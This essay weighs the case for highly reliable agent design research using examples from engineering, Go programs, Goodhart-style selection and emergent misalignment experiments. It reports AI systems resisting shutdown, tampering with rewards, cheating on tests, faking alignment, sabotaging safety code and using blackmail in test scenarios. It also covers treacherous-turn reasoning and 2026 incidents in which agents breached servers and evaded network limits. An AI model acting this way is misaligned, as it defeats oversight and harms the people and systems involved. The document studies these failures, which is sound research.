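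Designers may also foresee a failure but not know how likely it is. A dam builder, for example, may know about earthquakes but not how often a severe one will strike the valley. Or designers may know about a possible failure and do nothing to prevent it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the rubber seals might not hold in the cold, and managers launched anyway. More theory can reduce uncertainty about how likely a failure is, but it would have done little for Challenger's crew, because people already had the relevant knowledge and did not act on it.

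Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show where unknown unknowns enter an estimate of risk. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, one in a thousand such arguments is flawed, and the probability of catastrophe when the argument is flawed is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. More careful work on the failures already listed would hardly change the total.

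They then split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate for the case in hand, and C that the calculations are correct. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the argument is sound with probability 0.68. A perfect theory raises that only to 0.76, because the model and the calculations can still be wrong. If a perfect theory also made the right model easier to find, raising the second value from 0.8 to 0.95, the probability would be 0.90. Step 5 therefore depends a good deal on whether a theory of ideal reasoning would help people model the particular machine they are dealing with.

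Ord and colleagues mention a bug that shows how a mathematically correct method can fail when a computer runs it. For nine years, the standard Java libraries contained a faulty version of binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. The proof that binary search works assumes that whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, but Java's ordinary integers have a maximum. The code found the midpoint by adding two positions in the list. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed that maximum and come out negative, which made the search fail.

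### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and the July 1954 minutes of a government advisory committee give an expected range of 4 to 8. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

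The usual explanation is that the designers left out a nuclear reaction, which was an unknown unknown to them. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, they expected the heavier and more common kind, lithium-7, to be essentially inert. But a fast neutron can break a lithium-7 nucleus into helium and tritium, and tritium is an excellent fusion fuel. On this account, the physicists had a very good theory of the nucleus, but the explosion was more than twice as large as they expected because of one missing reaction. Ord and colleagues classed the test as a failure of the model rather than the theory.

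But the explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick, two physicists at Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. The first paper to report tritium from this reaction appeared in the same month as the test, and its estimate for one channel of the reaction was less than a sixth of the figure Los Alamos reached by July. But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other defect in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

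The yield was not a complete surprise either. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US defence agency's history of the test, describes a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave the scientific commanders an upper limit about as large as the actual yield, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft using a private upper limit above 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

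The islanders were harmed mainly because the planners misjudged the fallout. An earlier 10.4-megaton test, in November 1952, had left puzzlingly little measured contamination, and the planners concluded that they could fire the 1954 series without evacuating the nearby atolls. At midnight before the test, the commanders judged that fallout would need 12 to 15 hours to travel to Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and so should not reach it. Most of the debris went into the stratosphere and came down on Rongelap from there. *Castle Bravo* concludes that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even at the design yield. For comparison, the cloud from a 7-megaton test that April rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes.

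So most of the best-known example of an unknown unknown in a mature science doesn't fit the definition. The designers had allowed for the high yield, and the planners had specifically considered fallout on Rongelap but misjudged it. The part that does fit is whatever made the central estimate wrong, which people attributed to the wrong cause for decades.

The case is mixed evidence for the value of theory. Physicists with a good theory of the nucleus still predicted less than half the actual yield, and planners still read too much into one earlier test. But the physicists could calculate a ceiling, which people without a theory could not have done. A supporter of HRAD could fairly add that nuclear physics was mature in 1954 but the design of hydrogen bombs was not, since the first full-scale test had taken place only sixteen months before. Even so, this means that a mature fundamental theory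 was not enough to prevent the mistakes.

### How understanding is supposed to help

Soares's main argument is that designers who lack a theory of how a system should reason would rely on guesswork. They still have to decide how the system represents its own actions, what it does with conclusions it has not finished working out, and how it directs its effort at the problem its operators care about. They often make these decisions without noticing, as happened on a small scale with the AIXI variant that turned into an evidential decision theorist. Soares expected designers to use trial and error for many of the important decisions, and he thought methods for keeping a system's thinking on the right problem would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.

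Dewey mentioned that a theory could also give engineers a language for stating guarantees. Software already has such a language. Suppose two programs each add $10 to a bank balance of $100. Each reads the balance, adds $10 and writes the result back. If both read before either writes, both write $110 and one deposit is lost. The six steps can occur in 20 different orders, and 18 of them lose a deposit. But each program finishes so fast that the two seldom overlap, so a tester may never see the fault. If each program had ten steps, there would be 184,756 possible orders.

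Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, lets an engineer write requirements such as "the two programs never change the balance at the same time" and "a program that asks for access eventually gets it". A tool can then check these requirements against every possible order of steps in a model of the programs. This is the best support for step 5 that ordinary engineering offers, because the guarantee covers sequences of events that nobody considered individually. But it applies only to the requirements somebody thought to write down, so a check that no deposit is ever lost will not reveal that a thief can read the balance.

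Theory can also improve tests by showing which situations would distinguish a sound design from one that only looks sound. No number of tests on lists of ordinary length would have exposed the fault in the search routine, but anyone who knew that Java's integers have a maximum would have known to try a list of a billion entries.

The broadest claim is that one insight can help with many failures at once. Soares said that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so people who understand it will understand the system better in general. He said this was why MIRI studied it, rather than the prospect of a particular accident. According to Rice and Manheim, MIRI expects deconfusion to make safety problems easier to avoid, detect, fix and predict, but they complain that exactly how HRAD helps has remained vague. The bank example has a requirement,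 a model and a procedure for checking the model against the requirement, and nobody has yet produced the equivalent for an agent's reasoning as a whole.

### Failures that people worked out on paper

If thinking about idealised agents protects against unforeseen failures, it should already have uncovered some. Researchers did describe several before anyone saw them in a modern AI system.

Resistance to shutdown is the simplest example. Suppose a robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering a cup of coffee and expects to succeed 90% of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 20% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, the plan is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch raises that to 0.9, so the robot gains by disabling it unless the effort takes away more than 0.18, even if its goal doesn't mention survival. Stephen Omohundro made the argument informally in *The Basic AI Drives*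 (2008), writing that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless special precautions were taken.

The formal work came later and dealt mostly with remedies. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues studied an agent that is compensated for being switched off, so that it expects 0.9 either way. The compensation removes its reason to disable the switch, but gives it no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any machine it makes. The predicted resistance to shutdown has since appeared, though perhaps for a different reason. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs in which it had been told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to conflicting instructions, since the model had also been told to finish its tasks, and found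 that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear which took priority.

Reward tampering means that a system interferes with the signal that scores it instead of doing its task. It was observed before it was formally analysed. In 1983 Douglas Lenat described how a rule in his discovery program Eurisko had raised its own score by adding its name to the credits of other rules' valuable finds. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formally analysed idealised agents, related to AIXI, that could use a "delusion box" to rewrite what they observed. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box, while an agent that sought only knowledge would not. Dewey argued in the same year that reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, would pursue the reward at the expense of what people wanted. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series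 of tasks with exploitable scoring, then gave it access to the code for its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials.

A system may also acquire goals that its designers never chose, because training rewards behaviour without specifying the reasoning behind it. In early 2017, Taylor gave this concern as a main motive for HRAD. Powerful reasoning might arise inside a learned part that nobody understands, with a more or less random goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the concern at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Both arguments were informal. In a 2021 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. The experiment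 is a good example of a test designed from an argument, because the argument implied that they should separate two things that training had always kept together. It does not prove that the program contained anything like a plan.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a way that Solomonoff induction could fail. Some of the short programs it favours simulate whole universes, and a few of those universes might contain intelligent beings. Christiano argued that such beings could work out that somebody was using Solomonoff induction to make decisions. They could then arrange for their universe to produce correct predictions until an important moment, and a false one after that. If their program were five bits shorter than one that always predicts correctly, it would have 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. The data could not correct this in time, because the two programs would agree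 until the false prediction. The limit on the predictor's total errors would not prevent the failure either, since one mistake at the right moment may be enough to cause harm. Dewey listed the search for a "benign" universal prior among HRAD's topics. Nobody has observed this failure, and nobody can run the full procedure.

HRAD deserves some credit for this record, but less than a bare list of predictions suggests. Two of the arguments started from formal theory, the one about shutdown from expected utility and the one about hostile hypotheses from Solomonoff's formula. But in both cases people found the danger by informal reasoning, as they did for learned goals, and an actual program had tampered with its score decades before the formal model. The evidence supports careful thought about idealised agents, but it does not show that anyone needed a complete and satisfying theory to have these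 thoughts. The four cases were also selected for being striking. The Löbian obstacle, by contrast, has so far remained a problem only for theorists, since developers do not ask their systems to approve successors by formal proof.

Foreseeing a failure did not prevent it, either. Thirteen years after Ring and Orseau's paper, a model could still learn to edit its own reward. Nobody had fully fixed the problem, and a further theory of what reasoning is would help only if it led to a remedy.

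### How far the case rests on the unforeseen

Soares had some reservations about step 5. He told Dewey that MIRI did worry about unknown unknowns, but that he would emphasize them less because its researchers often focused on kinds of failure they considered easy to foresee. He gave logical uncertainty as an example.

This puzzled Dewey, who had thought that particular failures were the wrong way to understand HRAD. He asked for one or two failures that a HRAD topic would address. The example of logical uncertainty seemed to him to support his reading, because MIRI had explicitly not used a concrete failure to choose that problem.

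The follow-up, which Rice and Manheim credit to Soares, named several foreseeable kinds of failure. A system may steer towards extreme solutions at the edge of what its goal permits. It may pursue something that matches the intended goal while the system is weak but differs from it once the system is capable. Or it may have an incentive to mislead its programmers, if it expects their false beliefs to help it reach its goal. Soares expected that a better grasp of counterfactual reasoning, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently, would help people understand the first very capable systems, and so deal with deception, extreme solutions and unstable goals together. He denied that each research problem matched one failure, but said that MIRI would have had different priorities if it had expected a very different set of failures.

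The two accounts are compatible. MIRI used its picture of likely failures to decide what kind of understanding to look for, and within that it chose problems for their generality. But the difference in emphasis affects how anyone could check the case. In Dewey's wording, supporters could still say that the research guards against unknown problems even if it helped with no known ones. With Soares's version, critics can examine whether work on counterfactuals or logical uncertainty has made deception or extreme solutions any easier to prevent. He described how it might, but in this exchange he gave no example of it doing so.

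### Programs that play Go without a theory of logical uncertainty

AlphaGo is an awkward counterexample to the claim in step 2 that designers without a satisfying description will probably make many mistakes. This DeepMind program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The rules of Go determine which side wins from a given position with perfect play, but no computer can work out the answer for a typical position. AlphaGo therefore faced logical uncertainty at every move, and its designers had no general theory of logical uncertainty.

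They used a learned estimate of who was winning, together with a search that decides which line of play to examine next. In simplified form, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, p is a neural network's initial estimate of how promising it is, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. If c = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.55, p = 0.5 and n = 80 scores about 0.61. A rarely tried move with Q = 0.50, p = 0.1 and n = 4 scores 0.70, so the program looks at that one next. The formula gives a practical way to choose what to think about, a choice that a logical inductor leaves open.

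Taylor raised this difficulty in her account of the case for HRAD. She wrote that such search methods handle part of logical uncertainty without a full theory, that this had caused no apparent problem yet, and that later algorithms might handle more of it in the same way. MIRI had a strong intuition that they would not, but she admitted she was somewhat confused about the details. Dewey suggested an experiment in which researchers would try to use HRAD to work out how a program like AlphaGo might fail.

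Programs of this type did have a serious hidden flaw. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a freely available successor to AlphaGo that plays better than any human. In the version of the work published in 2023, the attacker won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker was otherwise a poor player, and human players learned to use the trick themselves. So step 2 is partly right, because designers without a theory had built a superhuman program with a gross flaw that years of ordinary play had not exposed. But Wang and his colleagues found the flaw by training an opponent to look for it, without using a theory of logical uncertainty. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, but new attacks still beat it.

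## Whether design mistakes would be catastrophic and whether they would show in time

KataGo lost some games of Go because of its flaw, and its developers could keep retraining it. Dewey's case depends on even minor mistakes being catastrophic (step 3) and on people being unable to step in afterwards (step 1). It needs both because a harmful flaw does limited damage if people can notice and fix it, and losing the power to intervene does no harm if the system already behaves well.

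### Small choices that are hard to undo

In Soares's version of step 3, the danger comes from early choices that look small. His example was how the C programming language stores text, which its designers decided in the early 1970s.

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. To store "cat", the programming language C puts the three letters in consecutive cells and a zero in the next one to mark the end. The alternative is to store the length first, so that the cells hold 3, c, a, t. Using a zero avoids the limit of 255 on a length stored in a single cell, but a program then has to read a piece of text to the end to find out how long it is. Suppose a program sets aside 8 cells for a user's name and the user types 20 letters. A simple copying routine continues until it reaches the zero, so it fills 21 cells, and the last 13 overwrite whatever came next in memory. Often the program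 just crashes. But if those cells hold the address of the instructions that the program will run next, somebody who chooses the letters carefully can take over the machine.

Storing the length would have made it quick and easy to check automatically whether text fits in the space available, though it would not have prevented every such error, since programmers would still have had to include the check. In November 1988 the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread itself across the internet, got into some machines through a C routine that read in text without checking whether it would fit. Soares pointed out that the choice not to store the length was still a major source of security holes decades later. By the time people understood the harm, so many programs relied on the convention that nobody could simply change it.

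The example fits Soares's version of step 3 better than Dewey's. A tiny early decision did become extremely expensive to reverse. But programmers have been able to patch the resulting holes one at a time, because C programs do nothing to prevent patching, and the damage has been tolerable. A mistake of this kind becomes a catastrophe only if something like step 1 is true.

Soares also thought that a serious flaw would usually not lead to catastrophe. A system with such a flaw would most likely just not work. It was also likely to be so obviously misaligned that its developers would see that deploying it was a very bad idea. If a safety-conscious team asked MIRI how its project would probably fail, he said, MIRI would answer that the team would either be unable to build advanced AI at all, or would easily see that its system was misaligned and be unable to align it in any reasonable time.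 He expected any large software product to have plenty of trivial flaws, and he did not ask for code free of bugs or proven safe.

A team in the second situation knows that its powerful system is misaligned but has no way to fix it. Whether this ends badly depends on whether the team and its competitors hold back. A theory of reasoning would then be useful mainly for finding a fix, since the team would already know about the problem.

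### The region of good enough behaviour

Paul Christiano thought that somewhat misjudging what people want would seldom be fatal. In a passage that Dewey quoted, he argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that they would disapprove of it killing the user. A system that starts with a slightly wrong idea of human preferences will still ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will help correct it. Christiano pictured the right behaviour at the centre of "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors", so designers only have to land somewhere inside it.

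How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the system can still be corrected. Suppose an assistant that books flights believes its user likes aisle seats when she prefers the window. If it asks before paying, she can correct it in a few seconds. Now suppose it gets her preferences right but treats her complaints as uninformative, so it learns nothing from them. It may do well for months, but she can't correct it when it does go wrong. The first kind of error leaves the system inside Christiano's crater, while the second removes the process that was supposed to move it towards the centre.

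Christiano allowed for this, writing that a bad outcome would require a badly wrong model of what humans want or, more likely, an important mistake in the "underlying framework". Such mistakes include much of what HRAD researchers worry about, such as errors in how a system treats correction or works out the consequences of its own actions. Both sides can therefore accept that people would survive small errors about preferences but might not survive small errors in the framework. They disagree about whether designers can get the framework right without a theory, perhaps by training on human judgement.

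### Choosing the best by an imperfect score

The crater is also less safe if the system, or the process that trains it, searches very hard for a high score. Suppose designers want candidates (plans, answers or whole trained models) with a high true value V, but can only see a score S = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. Let V and X each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The designers examine 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score.

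1. The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution is 3.24 on average. Designers who could see V directly would therefore get 3.24.
2. The score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its spread is √2, or about 1.41 times as large. The highest score is 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.58, on average.
3. V and X have the same distribution and count equally towards S, so on average each accounts for half of any given score.
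4. The chosen candidate therefore has a true value of about 4.58 / 2 = 2.29 on average.

By choosing on the imperfect score, the designers lose about 0.95, or 29% of the value they could have had. They will also be disappointed, because the candidate they chose is worth only half its score. But a candidate worth 2.29 is far better than the average one, which is worth 0, and searching more candidates still helps. With a million candidates, the designers would get about 3.44 by choosing on the score and 4.86 by choosing on true value. Even if the error were three times as large, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would still be worth about 1.02.

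So far the mathematics supports Christiano. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. It matters whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

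If value and error are both normally distributed, a candidate with a score of 20 is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to have a value of 10 and an error of 10 as a value of 0 and an error of 20, so a very high score is good evidence of high value. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x² when x is large, an error above 20 has a chance of 1 in 400, while the chance of a value above 10 is still only about 1 in 10²³. Almost every candidate with a score of 20 then has an ordinary value and a huge error.

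Kwa and colleagues proved the general result. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with the value, then

E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

The left side is the average true value of the candidates whose score is at least t. As the designers raise t, this average falls back to the average over all candidates, and the gain from selection disappears. If instead the error is independent with a light enough tail, and V has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit.

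This can happen more crudely if some candidates exploit a fault in the scoring. Suppose one in 100 does so and gains a bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten will have a bonus, and the one with the largest will win. The winner's true value will average about 0, no better than that of a candidate picked at random.

Developers who train language models on human ratings have a standard precaution against bad scores. They penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and they measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

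D(P‖Q) = Σ{x} P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Penalizing the divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after training can also fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the initial probability of an error above x is 1/x², so that errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million. If the model raises that probability to 1%, its average score rises by at least 10, and the divergence is only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the score still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The penalty practically vanishes while the average score stays high, and the average true value is about the same as before training.

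Existing reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. When they deliberately searched for text with extreme rewards, they found only modest rewards. But they thought that error and value were probably not independent in practice, and that later sources of reward might well be heavy-tailed. They also noted that designers can avoid the problem by capping the reward.

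The theorem supports a weaker conclusion for step 3 than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The designers end up with something no better than what they started with, and if that was harmless, they have only wasted their effort. The argument for catastrophe needs the further premise that the highest-scoring acts are harmful, for instance because a system takes resources that people need and uses them to raise its score. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does select for harmful behaviour.

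### Narrow mistakes with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

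Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on code was not essential to emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Only the models they trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a numerical score for each answer, not examples of bad answers.

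This is the best experimental support for step 3. A mistake in the training data that looks limited makes the model go wrong in areas the data never touched. The mistakes were not very minor, though. Wang and colleagues found misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. Ordinary bad text may also be less dangerous than these artificial examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written documents about villains and domination and did not reliably get the effect, but they did get it with questions and answers that a model generated from the same material.

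Wang and colleagues also have a plausible explanation. They split a network's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. A nasty character is more likely than a decent one to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens the nasty character and makes the model more likely to say other things that character would say.

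The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests showed any misalignment. So the researchers had found an early warning as well as an explanation by examining the internals of a trained network, without relying on a theory of how an ideal agent should reason.

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of trouble than artificial training on insecure code or bad advice. It happens in ordinary training whenever a model finds a way to earn reward that its trainers never intended. Late in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

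*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that training rewarded cheating but not honest work. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested the models in invented situations. In one, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitor that would detect misalignment. The models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse than those that had not.

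The effect varies. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, its score on their main test of misalignment stayed at 0%, although the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Cheap remedies and what they leave behind

Small repairs can also have large effects. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous response. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues did not claim that light training would fix every kind of misalignment.

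MacDiarmid and colleagues found a stranger remedy, inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer made it misaligned elsewhere, presumably because it was no longer learning to be a rule-breaker. Jose and Stastny got the same result, with scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. They also mention that another group's replication found no measurable benefit.

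Christiano could reasonably count these results in his favour, since a few sentences or a hundred examples brought the models back to good behaviour. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found that such remedies can hide the problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison and the rest were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

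They saw the same pattern with insecure code diluted with harmless conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When asked to format their answers as Python text, which resembled the training data, the models gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, even with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards did not remove the effect. Wang and colleagues did not report testing their 120-example repair with such cues, so it may also have left misalignment that the cues would bring out. Inoculation prompting left some misalignment too, which text resembling the inoculating instruction could bring out. The remedies did reduce the rate of bad answers, even when the cues were present.

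Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model without changing its later training. They first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work very well, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept to that view under hostile questioning. After it had learned to cheat, however, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models with no inoculation. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. A developer who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have predicted less misalignment, which is the kind of mistake step 2 concerns.

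Developers may soon be able to look for remedies on a much larger scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test training methods to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents worked with small models and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger one. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

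Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison is not entirely fair. The human researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of its lead is luck, just as the best of 1,000 candidates scores 4.58 but is worth 2.29. Some agents resubmitted a method unchanged in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded. They also found that when agents optimised for a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Using several tests and keeping one hidden is a practical way to address the selection problem without a theory of reasoning.

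But all of this work starts from failures that people can already describe and measure. Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any test to exist, and that nobody had checked whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research results are hard for people to judge, the work of AI researchers may contain systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if the AI researchers do not intend to deceive. The developers will then be confident in a system that is not aligned. So the agents' success is encouraging for known failures but has little bearing on the unknown unknowns of step 5.

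### Early failures, and systems that might wait

Dewey responded to the worry about unknown unknowns by arguing that if a lack of basic understanding exposes people to many unforeseen failures, some of them will probably appear in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who care about alignment will notice these failures and can turn to theory then, if the failures show that better theory is needed. It would be odd if every informative failure appeared only once systems were powerful enough to do enormous harm. He added that the early failures might still be too rare, too late or too hard to connect with missing theory.

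He also accepted that some failures would not appear early. The main example is the treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While a system is weak, it needs people's cooperation and they can switch it off. A misaligned system that understood this would behave well until it no longer needed them. In Bostrom's story, developers test their system in a closed environment and find that it becomes safer and more reliable as it becomes more intelligent. This reassures them, but a misaligned system clever enough to wait would produce the same record.

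One commenter on Dewey's write-up pointed out that the same thing could happen without deceit. A system's goals might match human goals in familiar circumstances and differ from them in unfamiliar ones. If it only reaches the unfamiliar circumstances after it has become very powerful, its good behaviour until then will have been sincere but won't show how it will behave afterwards. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained are a small-scale example. They behaved well on the standard questions and badly when a cue appeared, and nothing suggests that they were deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave.

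Another commenter argued that competition could lead a deceptive system to reveal itself. Suppose a misaligned system has a 2% chance of seizing power if it acts now, and a 50% chance if it waits, as long as no rival seizes power first. With no rivals, it should wait. But if it is one of 50 equally matched systems, its chance of being first is 1 in 50, so waiting gives it only a 1% chance. It should then act now, and 98% of the time people will stop it and learn something. The reply was that some systems might value what they could gain later so much that they would wait anyway. In this example, a later gain worth ten times as much would be enough. With many different systems, some would probably reveal themselves and others might not.

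### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their computer security skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. Fortune (2026) describes this as an extreme form of reward hacking, in which the agents cheated on the test and then attacked Hugging Face to cover it up. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* says they were looking for the test's answers.

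On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the test, and that a mistake in a contractor's set-up had given them internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access.

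These events bear out much of what Dewey said. Serious failures appeared while people could still contain them, and the companies changed their plans. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning. OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spend a total of six days there studying how the agents had behaved (METR, 2026).

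The companies were much slower to recognise the early signs than Dewey's argument requires. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged their improvised message board, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic's first incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic did not start reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

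Testing before release did not reveal the problem either. Anthropic said that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including an exercise with no legitimate solution. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

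More incidents followed the first round of pauses. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got round the restrictions on its network access during training. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. Tom's Hardware reports that the automatic shut-off failed and training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. It then suspended training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Halts Training AI Models Day After Bots Access US Census Data*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The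 incidents included failed attempts, and most had done no real harm.

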